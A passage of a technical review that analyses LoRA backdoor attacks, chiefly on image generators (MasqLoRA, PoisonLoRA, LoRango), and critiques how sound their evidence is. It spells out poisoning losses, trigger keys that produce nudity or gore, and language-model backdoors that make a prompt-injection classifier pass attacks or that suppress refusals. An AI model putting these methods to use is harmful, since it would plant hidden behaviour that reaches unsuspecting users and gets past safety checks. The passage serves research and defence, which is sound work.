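Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, had already trained triggers through LoRA. They wanted to show that a text-to-image model can carry a word trigger even if its text encoder stays untouched. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a rank-4 LoRA on two sets of captioned pictures, one of celebrity faces and one of 833 Pokémon. Every caption served twice in training, once as written and with its own picture, and once with a trigger word added at the end and a fixed target picture. The loss was the ordinary one for both pairs, with equal weight:

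L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² + ‖ε − ε̂(yₜ, t, c′)‖²

Here xₜ is the noisy version of the picture paired with caption c, yₜ is the noisy version of the target, and c′ is the encoded caption with the trigger.

Chou and colleagues tried ten triggers and measured how much each one changed the encoded captions, using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite vectors to 1 for vectors that point the same way. The nonsense word "mignneko" changed the captions a lot and worked well on both the face and Pokémon sets. The word "anonymous" also changed the face captions a lot and worked well there, but it changed the Pokémon captions little and worked badly on them. As the similarity rose, the target appeared about as often without the trigger as with it. Chou and colleagues put this down to the frozen text encoder, which gives the denoiser almost the same input for captions with and without the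 trigger.

In *VillanDiffusion*'s scenario, the attacker publishes a complete poisoned model, so LoRA was used to train the backdoor, not to spread it. In the abstract on the conference website, Lyu and colleagues call MasqLoRA, the main attack in this section, the first backdoor attack on text-to-image models to use the LoRA mechanism. *VillanDiffusion* contradicts that claim. The preprint claims only that MasqLoRA is the first systematic framework to deliver the attack through a separate LoRA file, which is easier to defend.

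Language-model researchers began studying adapter files earlier. *LoRATK* (2024) describes backdoors in adapters that already do a useful job. The trigger makes the model give slanted opinions or insert chosen content. Removing certain layers from such an adapter greatly weakened the backdoor but kept the useful function. This observation led to a way of inserting backdoors without training. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, considered an attacker who takes over someone else's published adapter without its training data. The attacker generates substitute data, trains a heavily poisoned copy and merges it with the original, keeping the original's values where they matter most to normal behaviour. On four of the six adapters tested, the method cut accidental activations by 50 to 70% compared with earlier attacks.

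Triggers for language models have since become more varied. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a study of defences, covers five kinds of attack on adapters. In one, the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase, and in another, the backdoor activates only when three triggers occur together. *LoRAScan* (2026), also about defence, tests 75 poisoned adapters on five language models.

### Why "cool car" is a difficult trigger

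MasqLoRA, short for Masquerade-LoRA, is the attack behind the earlier example of "car" and "cool car". The base model generates a car for both prompts, and its text encoder gives them similar vectors. Training on a picture of a cat captioned "cool car" adjusts the weights so that nearby vectors, including the one for "car", also lead to cats. Training on a photograph of a Lamborghini captioned "car" then undoes part of the adjustment. Lyu and colleagues call this "semantic conflict" and argue that it makes ordinary training on poisoned data fail.

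They blame the low rank of the update in particular. They compare it to a low-pass filter, which lets gradual changes through and blocks abrupt ones, but they give no derivation. The arithmetic of a single layer supports only part of the argument. Take two text vectors, h₁ for "car" and h₂ for "cool car". A LoRA update BA changes the difference between the layer's two outputs by

BA(h₂ − h₁)

The length of this change is at most σ · ‖h₂ − h₁‖, where σ is the largest factor by which BA stretches any vector. If the two vectors nearly coincide, σ has to be large to separate the outputs, whatever the rank of BA. Even a rank-1 update can separate two vectors that aren't identical if it responds strongly to the direction in which they differ. But a low-rank update has fewer directions available, so a change that separates this pair is more likely to disturb other prompts. Close prompts are therefore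 difficult to separate for any method that changes weights, and low rank may make this harder. Huang and colleagues saw something similar with DreamBooth, which has no rank limit, when the trigger "beautiful car" disturbed both of its words.

### Moving the trigger to a new place

Lyu and colleagues train LoRA weights in the text encoder as well as the denoiser. This lets them move the encoding of "cool car" away from "car" and towards "cat". The denoiser already draws cats when it receives the encoding of "cat", so it has less to learn.

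An extra loss term, which they call a contrastive loss, does the moving:

L_con = (1 − s_p)² + (1 + s_n)²

Here s_p is the cosine similarity between the trigger's current encoding and that of the target, "cat", and s_n is its similarity to the encoding of the benign word, "car". The vectors for "cat" and "car" come from the unmodified text encoder and stay fixed during training. The first part shrinks as the trigger approaches "cat", and the second shrinks as it moves away from "car". The full formula averages this expression over all trigger tokens in a batch.

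Invented similarities make the behaviour of the formula clearer. Suppose that "cat" and "car" have a similarity of 0.6 to each other.

| Position of the trigger's vector | s_p, to "cat" | s_n, to "car" | L_con |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.90 | 3.77 |
| Exactly on "cat" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 2.56 |
| Past "cat", at right angles to "car" | 0.80 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| At the lowest possible loss | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.61 |

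The loss is zero only if s_p is 1 and s_n is −1. The trigger would then have to point exactly towards "cat" and exactly away from "car", which is possible only if "cat" and "car" are opposites. For a similarity k between target and benign word, the lowest value the loss can take is

2 · (1 − √((1 − k)/2))²

This gives 0.61 for k = 0.6 and 1.21 for k = 0.9. The loss stays further from zero when the two words are more alike.

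The table also shows that the loss keeps falling after the trigger has passed "cat". The loss is lowest in the direction of the "cat" vector minus the "car" vector, where the trigger in this example resembles "cat" less than it did before training. This term alone would therefore not turn the trigger into a precise alias of the target, which is the aim Lyu and colleagues describe. In their experiments, the denoising loss also applies, and it favours encodings from which the denoiser can draw the cats in the training pictures. They don't test the two parts of the formula separately, so it is unknown how much the push away from "car" contributes.

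### More weight on the early steps

The other change concerns the denoising loss. The first steps of generation, when the latent is almost pure noise, settle the overall layout of a picture, and the later ones fill in details. Lyu and colleagues therefore give poisoned training pictures more weight at the noisy steps:

w(t) = 1 + α · t/T

Here t is the step number, which is highest when the noise is strongest, and T is the total number of steps. Benign pictures always have a weight of 1.

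The change also increases the poisoned pictures' total weight in training. With α = 5, the value Lyu and colleagues chose, a poisoned picture has a weight of 6 at the noisiest step and 3.5 on average. Poisoned pictures made up 30% of the training data, so they had about 60% of the total weight (0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, against 0.7 for the benign ones). A uniform increase in weight might have had some of the same effect, but Lyu and colleagues don't report testing one.

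The full loss adds the two terms together for poisoned pictures, with a number λ that sets the strength of the contrastive one:

L = L_denoising + λ · L_con

For benign pictures only the denoising loss applies.

### Results with an object adapter

In the main experiment, the adapter was advertised as drawing a car, but the trigger "cool car" made it draw a cat, a dog or a plane instead. Lyu and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL. SDXL has two text encoders, so they averaged the similarities from both. For each target, they generated 5,000 images from "a photo of a cool car" to measure the attack and 5,000 from "a photo of a car" to measure normal use. They then averaged the results over the three targets.

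For comparison, they trained a standard LoRA on the same poisoned data with the ordinary loss.

| Adapter | Base model | ASR | CLIP score, benign prompt | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless LoRA | SD v1.5 | 0% | 32.36 | 11 million |
| Plainly poisoned LoRA | SD v1.5 | 5.4% | 32.26 | 15 million |
| MasqLoRA | SD v1.5 | 99.8% | 31.42 | 28 million |
| Harmless LoRA | SDXL | 0% | 32.61 | 140 million |
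| Plainly poisoned LoRA | SDXL | 4.9% | 32.31 | 180 million |
| MasqLoRA | SDXL | 99.6% | 32.01 | 210 million |

At a rate of 99.8%, roughly 30 of 15,000 triggered images failed to show the target. Normal use suffered little, with the CLIP score falling by 0.9 points on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 0.6 on SDXL compared with a harmless adapter. FID, measured against a harmless adapter's pictures, was 15.97 on Stable Diffusion v1.5, only slightly worse than the plainly poisoned adapter's 15.54.

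These figures come from one triggered prompt and one benign prompt. The thousands of images make the rates precise for those two prompts, but they don't show how the adapter responds to "a cool red car in the rain", or to "cool" in front of another noun. If "cool" on its own produced cats, users would notice quickly. Lyu and colleagues also don't report how well the adapter draws things unrelated to cars, such as clocks or backpacks, which is where Huang and colleagues found so much damage in their DreamBooth models.

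The plainly poisoned adapter is also smaller than MasqLoRA, with about half as many parameters (15 million) on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Lyu and colleagues don't explain the difference. They attribute the failure of plain training partly to limited capacity, so the comparison should have used adapters of equal size.

The MasqLoRA researchers also rebuilt three earlier attacks from published code and tested them on Stable Diffusion v1.5. BadT2I had a success rate of 75.2%, the method of Huang and colleagues 82.5%, and EvilEdit, which edits the model's weights directly, 98.3%. All three had CLIP scores between 27 and 29, well below the clean model's 33.12. MasqLoRA's success rate is almost equal to EvilEdit's, so its main advantages over EvilEdit are less damage to ordinary pictures in these tests and easier delivery.

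### Results with style adapters

In a second scenario, the adapter offered an artistic style and the backdoor target was unsafe content. Lyu and colleagues combined six styles, such as pixel art, oil painting and cyberpunk, with six kinds of content: nudity, violence, horror, gore, deformity and self-harm. The benign prompt was "a picture, [style name] style", and the triggered prompt had "high-quality" in the middle.

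ASR ranged from 75.1% to 88.1% over the 36 combinations and averaged about 81%. Lyu and colleagues don't say why it was lower than for objects. One possible reason is that horror or deformity is a matter of degree, so Gemini, which judged the images, had a less clear-cut decision to make than whether a picture shows a cat.

The trigger makes this scenario more worrying than the "cool car" one, because people often add words like "high-quality" to image prompts in the hope of a better picture. Someone who downloads such an adapter to make illustrations could set off the backdoor without knowing about it, though at these rates they would probably soon delete the file.

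Lyu and colleagues conclude that the attack didn't noticeably affect the advertised styles. They report FID values of 28.6 to 32.7 and CLIP scores of 28.6 to 31.6 for benign prompts, but no figures for harmless adapters of the same styles, so this conclusion is hard to check. They also report no plainly poisoned style adapter, so their evidence that plain poisoning fails comes entirely from "cool car".

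### Which parts of the method matter

Lyu and colleagues varied four settings of the object attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5: the rank, the length of training, λ and α. Without the contrastive loss (λ = 0), ASR was low, and it rose steeply as they increased λ. This test partly makes up for the unequal sizes in the main comparison, because they kept the rank fixed while varying λ. Even at MasqLoRA's size, training without the contrastive loss fails to plant the backdoor reliably.

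Once the attack worked nearly every time, a still higher λ damaged the adapter's advertised function. FID rose, and prompts for a plain "car" began to produce cats.

This probably happens because the formula compares the trigger with the original vector for "car" but has no term that keeps the adapter's own encoding of "car" in place. Only the denoising loss on the benign car pictures does that. A change to the text encoder that moves "cool car" a long way will tend to move "car" too, and when λ is large, the loss on the car pictures has too little influence to prevent it. The two prompts therefore still conflict in MasqLoRA, and the attack depends on a balance between the losses.

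Weighting the early steps more heavily mattered less. It mainly made the pictures of the target clearer, and ASR was already close to perfect in the rank tests, where α was only 1. Above α = 5, both image quality and ASR got worse.

The large distance between "car" and "cool car" in the altered encoder is also unusual for an adapter, and Lyu and colleagues propose using it for detection.

### Runs by other teams

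In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) trained 240 MasqLoRA adapters, half for objects and half for styles, to test a detector. They used the original settings with 30 benign concepts, six triggers and six targets. They write that the adapters produced both the benign and target images well, but give no success rates. Their work suggests that MasqLoRA isn't limited to cars.

They also found that, in the attacks they examined, most fragments of a trigger and most tokens with vectors close to it could set off the backdoor too. For example, a backdoor whose trigger contains "fashion" might also respond to "fashionable". This side effect exposes more people to the attacker's target but also makes discovery more likely.

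*LoRango* (2026), a study of an attack that needs two adapters, reports an ASR of 90.3% for MasqLoRA on SDXL, compared with the original 99.6%. The 90.3% figure comes from 3,000 images, but the prompts and targets are unclear. The CLIP score reported with it, 32.01, is identical to the one Lyu and colleagues published, so it is uncertain how many of the figures are new measurements. Even at 90%, the attack would work far more often than the plainly poisoned adapter.

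### Does plain poisoning fail in general?

Lyu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't plant a good backdoor by simply training a LoRA on poisoned data, "especially in stealthy scenarios", where the backdoor has to coexist with a good advertised function. *VillanDiffusion* is a counterexample to the broad version of this claim. Chou and colleagues used the ordinary loss, a rank of only 4 and a frozen text encoder, yet the trigger "mignneko" reliably produced the target and ordinary pictures were still good. Liu and Zhang trained 120 adapters with this method, using five triggers and 24 targets, and write that these also worked.

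The failures in *VillanDiffusion* support a narrower version of this claim. Triggers that barely changed the caption didn't work, even though the method was the same, which suggests that success depends on the distance between the triggered and ordinary prompts. The comparison isn't exact, since Chou and colleagues trained for 50,000 steps and gave the triggered and ordinary captions equal weight, whereas only 30% of the pictures used by Lyu and colleagues were poisoned.

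Plain poisoning also works in language-model adapters. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to recognize prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a language model's instructions. The trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", made the adapter classify an attack as harmless. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 ordinary ones, the attack success rate at rank 16 was 100%, and accuracy on normal inputs was about 95%. With ten poisoned examples, the attack almost never worked.

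Lelle's results also provide some evidence that rank matters. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 8 reached only 52.8%, while those of rank 16 and 32 reached 100%. Accuracy on normal inputs was nearly the same for all three, so a low rank can limit a backdoor without limiting the advertised function, as Lyu and colleagues suppose. But the results are weak evidence about a pair like "car" and "cool car", because switching between two one-word answers is much simpler than drawing a different object, and Lelle's trigger is a string that ordinary inputs hardly ever contain.

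However, Chen and colleagues write in the PoisonLoRA paper that earlier LoRA attacks fail to plant a reliable backdoor under their conditions. Those conditions are stricter than those of Lyu and colleagues because the backdoor must also survive a change of base model and merging with other adapters. An attack that fails under them could still work on the base model for which the attacker trained it.

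The 5.4% doesn't quite fit the explanation. Lyu and colleagues predict that conflicting training leads to unstable, highly random output. If the adapter could not tell the two prompts apart, it might draw cats for roughly 30% of both, matching their share of the training pictures. In *VillanDiffusion*, the target appeared about equally often for both kinds of caption when they were too similar. The LoRA trained by plain poisoning instead drew the target in about one triggered image in twenty and handled plain "car" nearly as well as a harmless adapter. Its triggered images also matched the description of the benign object better than that of the target. The poisoned pictures seem to have had little effect on it. The conflict could still be the cause, if the more numerous car pictures outweighed the poisoned ones, but too little training or too little weight on the poisoned pictures would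 produce the same result.

An adapter poisoned through ordinary training, with the same data and size but a rare string in place of "cool car", would help separate these explanations. Lyu and colleagues don't report this test. Without it, the low success rate is good evidence only about triggers that closely resemble the advertised word. It gives no reason to think an adapter is safe because its maker used an ordinary training script. MasqLoRA's extra losses matter most when the attacker wants unsuspecting users to type the trigger.

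## Attack experiments with adapters that are merged or loaded together

People often combine several adapters, such as one for a character, another for an oil-painting style and a third for finer detail. Some then merge a combination they like and upload the result as a new resource. Chen and colleagues cite a Civitai search for "lora merge" that returned 20,802 results in 2025. An attacker must expect other people's adapters to disturb a backdoor. But merging may also carry the backdoor into files the attacker never touched, and in one attack the trigger is a second adapter.

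### Adding weight changes

When a user co-loads two adapters, a layer that both of them change has the weights

W = W₀ + α₁B₁A₁ + α₂B₂A₂

The numbers α₁ and α₂ are the strengths, which the user can set separately for each adapter and which are often close to 1. For an input vector h, the layer's output is

W₀h + α₁B₁A₁h + α₂B₂A₂h

If the first adapter contains a backdoor, adding a harmless second adapter doesn't remove it, because the first adapter's contribution for a given layer input h, α₁B₁A₁h, doesn't depend on the second. The harmless adapter can still interfere by changing the layer's output, so that later layers receive inputs that the attacker's training didn't cover. It may also push the image toward different content.

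Merging permanently stores the sum of the adapters' changes, and nobody can tell from the sum alone which part came from which adapter. Adding the changes at full strength keeps the backdoor's contribution the same size, while averaging two files halves it. After five rounds of averaging, 1/32 of it is left.

### Stacked MasqLoRA adapters

Lyu and colleagues tested loading up to four MasqLoRA adapters together on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each adapter changes where the text encoder maps a phrase like "cool car". The CLIP scores are for ordinary prompts.

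| Adapters loaded | Object backdoor, ASR | Object adapters, CLIP score | Style backdoor, ASR | Style adapters, CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 31.22 | 81.4% | 30.6 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 31.1 | 77.2% | 27.3 |
| 3 | 94.5% | 30.8 | 68.7% | 25.9 |
| 4 | 91.6% | 27.3 | 65.5% | 23.4 |

The object backdoor lost about 8 percentage points and the style backdoor about 16. Lyu and colleagues suspect that style adapters conflict with each other more, which is plausible because each one is meant to change the whole picture.

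According to the table's heading, all the stacked adapters were MasqLoRAs. The test measures how backdoored adapters disturb one another, but a real user would more likely load one of them with several harmless ones. Lyu and colleagues don't say whether the four adapters shared a trigger. If they did, "cool car" might have had to produce a cat, a dog and a plane at once. They also don't report results for four harmless adapters, so the drop in CLIP score could be a normal effect of loading four adapters at full strength, in which case it wouldn't make a user suspicious.

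### Hijacked words and secret keys

The PoisonLoRA study by Chen and colleagues, due to appear at the computer security conference CCS in November 2026, covers two kinds of attack.

In concept hijacking, the adapter redirects a common word. In one example, "sportswear" produces clothes with a Nike logo. In another, "sexy" adds a patch with the address of a phishing site that Chen and colleagues invented for the test. The victims are ordinary users who type the word together with the adapter's activation word.

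In task injection, a secret key such as "pwd=123" in the prompt produces nudity, and a different key produces bloody images. Ordinary users will almost never type these keys. The attacker uses them or sells them to others, so this attack deceives the sharing site more than the person who downloads the file. The site may filter the word "nude" from prompts in its online generator, but it has no reason to filter the key.

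Both attacks start from a popular adapter that someone else made. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could copy a paid adapter and offer a poisoned version for free.

For concept hijacking, they use the original adapter to generate fewer than 20 clean pictures, then make an altered copy of each with the logo or web address and add the hijacked word to its caption. A new adapter learns from both sets:

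L = ‖ε̂_new(z, t, c) − ε̂_orig(z, t, c)‖² + λ₁‖ε̂_new(z′, t, c′) − ε‖² + λ‖ε̂_new(z, t, c) − ε‖²

Here z is the noisy latent of a clean picture and c is its encoded caption, while z′ and c′ are the corresponding values for the altered copy. The first term makes the new adapter predict the same noise as the original one, which transfers the original's style. The second term is the ordinary denoising loss for the altered pictures, and the third is the same loss for the clean ones.

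Task injection needs no pictures. It edits the adapter's changes to the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, through which the text steers the picture. If ΔW is the adapter's original change to such a matrix and ΔŴ the edited one, the edit aims for

(W + αΔŴ)c_key ≈ (W + αΔW)c_forbidden

(W + αΔŴ)c ≈ (W + αΔW)c for ordinary text c

The rest of the denoiser then receives nearly the same keys and values for "pwd=123" as it would for "nude", while other text has its usual effect. The "cool car" attack has to separate two prompts with similar encodings, but few ordinary prompts should have an encoding close to that of a made-up password like "pwd=123", so editing it disturbs less. The edit took 17 seconds on Chen and colleagues' machine. Training a hijacked adapter took 17 to 25 minutes, compared with about five minutes for a harmless one.

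#### Success rates

Chen and colleagues attacked seven adapters from Civitai, all made for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Two imitate fantasy artists, three produce line art, oil paintings or 3D renderings, and two produce a certain type of character. Their download counts ranged from 220 to 1.1 million. For each adapter, they built a dataset from the example pictures on its page and 30 pictures they generated with it. The paper describes seven datasets, although its abstract mentions six. They trained the poisoned adapters on DreamShaper, a popular fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion, and tested them on eight such base models from Civitai and Liblib, a Chinese sharing site.

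The main experiment used five adapters per scenario and 500 images per setting. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the images, and people checked the ones it rejected.

| Attack | Trigger | Backdoor target | ASR, range | ASR, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept hijacking | "sexy" | Web address | 86–98% | 93% |
| Concept hijacking | "sportswear" | Nike logo | 91–96% | 93% |
| Task injection | Secret key | Nudity | 85–99% | 89% |
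| Task injection | Secret key | Bloody image | 90–100% | 97% |

The averages are lower than the "approximately 100%" in the abstract, but the backdoor still works nearly every time. The Nike figures slightly overstate its effect because the trigger and target are related. DreamShaper drew a Nike logo for 13.8% of prompts with "sportswear" without adapters, and for 4 to 11% with harmless adapters.

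In this experiment the target rarely appeared without the trigger. On neutral prompts, the poisoned adapters produced it at most four percentage points more often than the harmless originals, and at most six points more often when the prompt included the activation word. The difference was larger in some tests with the sites' own generators. Without the trigger, the Nike adapter produced its logo in up to 24% more images on Civitai and 27% more on Liblib, depending on the sampler (the rule for removing noise from step to step). A backdoor that showed its target this often wouldn't be well hidden, though a user might take the logos for a quirk of the adapter.

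Injecting a key also made some images match their prompts less well. In the bloody-image scenario, images made with the activation word had CLIP scores 8 to 18% lower than the original adapter's. Chen and colleagues call such deviations acceptable. In blind comparisons, people preferred the hijacked adapters' pictures to the originals' 40 to 60% of the time, so the two were about equally attractive.

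For the tests on the sites, Chen and colleagues uploaded the hijacked adapters privately and deleted them afterwards. They left out sexual and bloody images, which would have broken the sites' rules. On Civitai, the logo appeared in 96 to 100% of triggered images and the web address in 85 to 100%.

### Training for conditions the attacker can't predict

To prepare the backdoor for other base models, strengths and companion adapters, Chen and colleagues treat everything the user changes as if it were a change to the adapter. Suppose the user's base model differs from the attacker's by δ, and the user sets the strength to α + a instead of α. If Δ is the adapter's weight change, the combined weights are

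W₀ + δ + (α + a)Δ = W₀ + α(Δ + e)

where

e = (δ + aΔ) / α

A second adapter fits into the same formula because its weight change is another part of δ. At each training step, the method first shifts the adapter's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then calculates the correction at these shifted weights and applies it to the original weights. This favours adapters that still work when their weights, or the weights around them, change a little.

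The argument covers only small shifts of a suitable kind. The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes the adapter can make any weight change, but a LoRA's low rank rules out most of them. A different base model can also change layers that the adapter doesn't touch.

The hijacked adapters had an ASR between 83% and 100% on seven base models that they hadn't been trained on. All the models were compatible with adapters for Stable Diffusion v1.5, so the results don't show whether the attack would work on a model with a different architecture.

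Changing the strength had a much larger effect. If a user lowers it from 1 to 0.5, the formula gives e = −Δ/2, a shift half as large as the adapter. With the oil-painting, line-art and two fantasy-art adapters, the web address appeared in 98 to 100% of images at full strength but in none at 0.5. At 0.5, the logo still appeared in 32 to 54% of images and the bloody content in 8 to 30%. The attack is robust only near full strength, although Chen and colleagues call it robust across typical strengths. A user who lowers an adapter's strength to combine it with others may unknowingly disable the backdoor.

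Turning up an adapter's strength can expose the backdoor. At a strength of 1.5, the line-art adapter added the web address to 66% of images whose prompts didn't contain "sexy".

### Does a backdoor survive merging?

Chen and colleagues merged the poisoned oil-painting adapter with a harmless character adapter in three proportions. The first row of the table gives the results for the poisoned adapter alone.

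| Poisoned : harmless | Web address, "sexy" only | Web address, "sexy" and oil-painting activation word | Nudity, secret key only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 88.6% | 97.6% | 89.0% |
| 1 : 0.66 | 82.8% | 98.6% | 88.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.0% | 97.6% | 80.4% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 29.4% | 75.2% | 46.4% |

Merging the adapters at equal strength had no effect on the web address as long as the prompt included the oil-painting adapter's activation word. Giving the harmless adapter one and a half times the weight made all the backdoors less reliable, but the nudity key still worked nearly half the time.

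The activation word made the most difference in the 1 : 1.5 merge. When the prompt contained "sexy", the ASR was 21.8% with only the harmless adapter's activation word, 75.2% with only the poisoned adapter's, and 72.8% with both. Chen and colleagues conclude that activating the merged styles strengthens the attack, but the figures suggest that the poisoned adapter's word is what strengthens it. A user who merges the two files mainly for the character and rarely asks for oil paintings would therefore see the web address less often.

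They don't say whether their merges add or average the weight changes, but the results suggest addition. Averaging would have halved the poisoned adapter's strength in the 1 : 1 merge. At half strength, this adapter never produced the web address, but the merged file produced it in 97.6% of images. If the merges do add the changes, the drop at 1 : 1.5 would come from interference by the stronger harmless adapter, not from a reduction in the poisoned adapter's strength.

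#### A chain of merges

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned adapter with a harmless one in equal proportions, then merged the result with another, repeating this for up to five merges. They generated 100 images per setting on Civitai. The ASR was 100% for both the Nike logo and the web address after two to five merges. The logo appeared by accident in 7% of images after two merges and 14% after three, but not after four or five.

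This shows that a backdoor can pass into files several steps away from the attacker's upload. Deleting the original file would not remove the backdoor from these later files, and their makers would not know they had published one. Chen and colleagues recommend that sites record which files went into a merge to trace its lineage.

However, the result probably depends on adding the weight changes at full strength. If each merge had averaged the two files, about 3% of the poisoned adapter's weight change would have remained after five merges, and the strength tests make it very unlikely that the web address would still have appeared. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the backdoor survives every common way of merging. It also stops at five merges, although the abstract claims that the backdoor survives more.

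The paper's comparison with virus-like spread is a forecast, because the researchers did all the merging themselves and no other user could download the poisoned files. To show that copies of popular adapters attract users, they uploaded harmless variants, which gained over 100 downloads within 24 hours. This makes it plausible that users would download a poisoned copy, but it doesn't measure how many would merge it and upload the result.

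It is also unclear how much the special training contributes. Chen and colleagues don't report merging tests for an adapter trained without it. MasqLoRA has no comparable step, yet its object backdoor reached an ASR of 91.6% with four adapters loaded. Adding adapters together may preserve much of a working backdoor even without such training.

### A second adapter as the trigger

In the experiments so far, a word in the prompt triggers the backdoor, and other adapters can only interfere with it. *LoRango*, published in September 2026, describes a pair of adapters that contain no trigger word. Each works as described on its page when loaded alone, but together they redirect the picture, whatever the prompt. According to the same study, Sihao Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (2026) had already applied this idea to language models, using adapters that look harmless alone but together suppress a model's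 refusals.

The attack uses two adapters, called the Signature and the Payload. The Signature adds a faint pattern to the denoiser's activations, and the Payload changes the picture when that pattern is present. Both are ordinary LoRA files that work with standard software. Neither contains code to check for the other file, so the pattern must be detected through the denoiser's own computation.

#### Why a purely linear layer can't do this

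The effect of the combination itself is whatever remains after subtracting the effects of the separate adapters:

I = y(S + P) − y(S) − y(P) + y(none)

Here y(S + P) is the output with both adapters, y(S) and y(P) are the outputs with one of them, and y(none) is the output of the base model. In a linear layer where S and P are the two weight changes, this interaction term is always zero:

(W₀ + S + P)h − (W₀ + S)h − (W₀ + P)h + W₀h = 0

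If the whole denoiser worked like this, testing the adapters separately would be enough to predict what they do together. But a denoiser contains nonlinear steps, and even a simple multiplication creates an interaction. Suppose a block multiplies two numbers, v and g, and the Payload adds p to v while the Signature adds s to g:

(v + p)(g + s) − v(g + s) − (v + p)g + vg = ps

The product ps is zero unless both adapters are present.

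Stable Diffusion's denoiser has blocks of this kind, called GEGLU blocks. They compute

V(h) · GELU(G(h))

where V(h) is the value and G(h) the gate, which controls how much of the value gets through. The function GELU(x) multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. It is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones.

#### How the two branches cancel

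Inside such a block, the Payload sets up two branches that push the picture in opposite directions. One has a gate that the Signature can shift, and the other stays at a reference level. Their combined effect is approximately

u · [GELU(b + δ) − GELU(b)]

In this formula, b is the gate's normal level, δ is the shift caused by the partner adapter, and u is the change the Payload would make to the block's output. Without a partner, δ is zero and the branches cancel for any b. If b is 1, for example, the first branch alone would let through 0.84 of the change, and the second removes the same amount.

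To use invented numbers, let b be 0. A matching Signature that shifts the gate by 2 gives GELU(2), or about 1.95, which almost doubles the Payload's change. A Signature from another pair might shift the gate by only 0.05, giving GELU(0.05), or about 0.03, which would hardly affect the picture. The matching shift is 40 times as large as the other but has about 75 times the effect.

The shift δ is the inner product of the Signature's pattern, a vector c, and a reader vector w in the Payload, multiplied by the pattern's amplitude. The inner product is large when the vectors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles. Attackers can therefore make several Signature-Payload pairs by choosing patterns that are nearly at right angles to each other, which is easy for vectors with hundreds of numbers.

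The picture must not shift the gate much, or the Payload would respond to certain subjects without its partner. To prevent this, *LoRango* uses the normalization step before the block, which subtracts the average from its inputs. A suitably weighted sum of the normalized numbers therefore has the same value for every picture, which gives the gate a stable level.

The formula describes one path in one layer, and the paper presents it as an approximation. The complete attack repeats the arrangement in four to eight layers. The ASR was 46% with one layer, 70% with four and 99% with eight. With one layer, CLIP measured almost no movement towards the target (0.001, compared with 0.085 for eight layers), yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the images, counted nearly half of them as successes. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which suggests that some of the counted successes are much less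 obvious than others.

### How reliably the pairs worked

The main test used 3,000 images for each condition and base model.

| Adapters loaded | ASR, Stable Diffusion v1.5 | ASR, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless versions, one at a time | 0% | 0% |
| Signature only | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| Payload only | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Matching pair | 97.9% | 98.7% |

Further tests covered four kinds of target: a different object, a different overall style, a different material and a disrupted scene. With 100 images for each, the ASR was 98 to 100%. It was lower for unsafe targets such as nudity and violence, reaching at least 80% in 17 of 24 combinations. The attack also worked on a fine-tuned version of SDXL without retraining, and in small tests on two newer generators, SD3 and FLUX.

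To test whether the wrong partner could set off a Payload, the researchers built four pairs and tried all 12 mismatched combinations. The target appeared in six of 1,200 images (0.50%), three of them from the same combination. With eight pairs, it appeared in none of 5,600 mismatched images. But the eight pairs were stronger and changed their adapters' normal pictures about twice as much, so the researchers treat the four-pair version as the main one.

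All these mismatched adapters came from the same attack and had patterns chosen to be different. *LoRango* doesn't report what happens when a user loads only the Payload with ordinary adapters. An ordinary adapter is unlikely to produce the right pattern by chance, but it changes the numbers that reach the gate, and nobody designed it to leave b unaffected.

Loading ordinary adapters alongside a matching pair did little to stop the attack. With four unrelated adapters loaded, the ASR was 99% for the object target, 95% for the material and scene targets, and 87% for the style target. This is consistent with the other stacking tests, in which style backdoors were also more sensitive.

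If someone permanently merged both halves of a pair into one file, the trigger condition would always be met, so the file would redirect nearly every picture. Its maker would probably notice before sharing it. If someone merged only one half, the new file might look normal until it was loaded with the other half. *LoRango* tests neither case.

### Inspecting files and pairs

A site that checks each adapter by generating pictures with it could approve both halves of such a pair. Testing all combinations quickly becomes impractical. A collection of 10,000 adapters contains

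10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

different pairs, or about 50 million. At one second per test, checking the adapters individually would take less than three hours, while checking the pairs would take about 19 months. The collection also contains about 167 billion groups of three. Real sites are larger than this: according to a case study by the computing company Runpod that Chen and colleagues cite, users of Civitai train 868,069 LoRAs a month.

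The calculation is a strong argument against testing every pair, but an inspector has other options. A site with its own generator can see which adapters its users load together and test the most common combinations first. It can also check the finished pictures for the target, whichever files caused it. Neither measure protects people who generate pictures on their own computers. A program that examines weights might also recognize a Signature or Payload from its file alone, and would then need to check each file only once. The Payload's opposing branches are unusual and might leave a recognizable trace, though *LoRango* doesn't test this.

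Even individually, the adapters showed the target in 2.8 to 4.6% of images, compared with 0% for the harmless versions. An inspector who generated 100 images with one adapter from a pair could expect three to five to show the target, and would have at least a 94% chance of getting at least one if the images were independent. Recognizing the target is harder, because the inspector doesn't know what it is. A naked person in a set of landscapes would stand out, but a slightly different material might not. The claim that inspecting adapters individually isn't enough is therefore better supported for subtle targets than for obvious ones.

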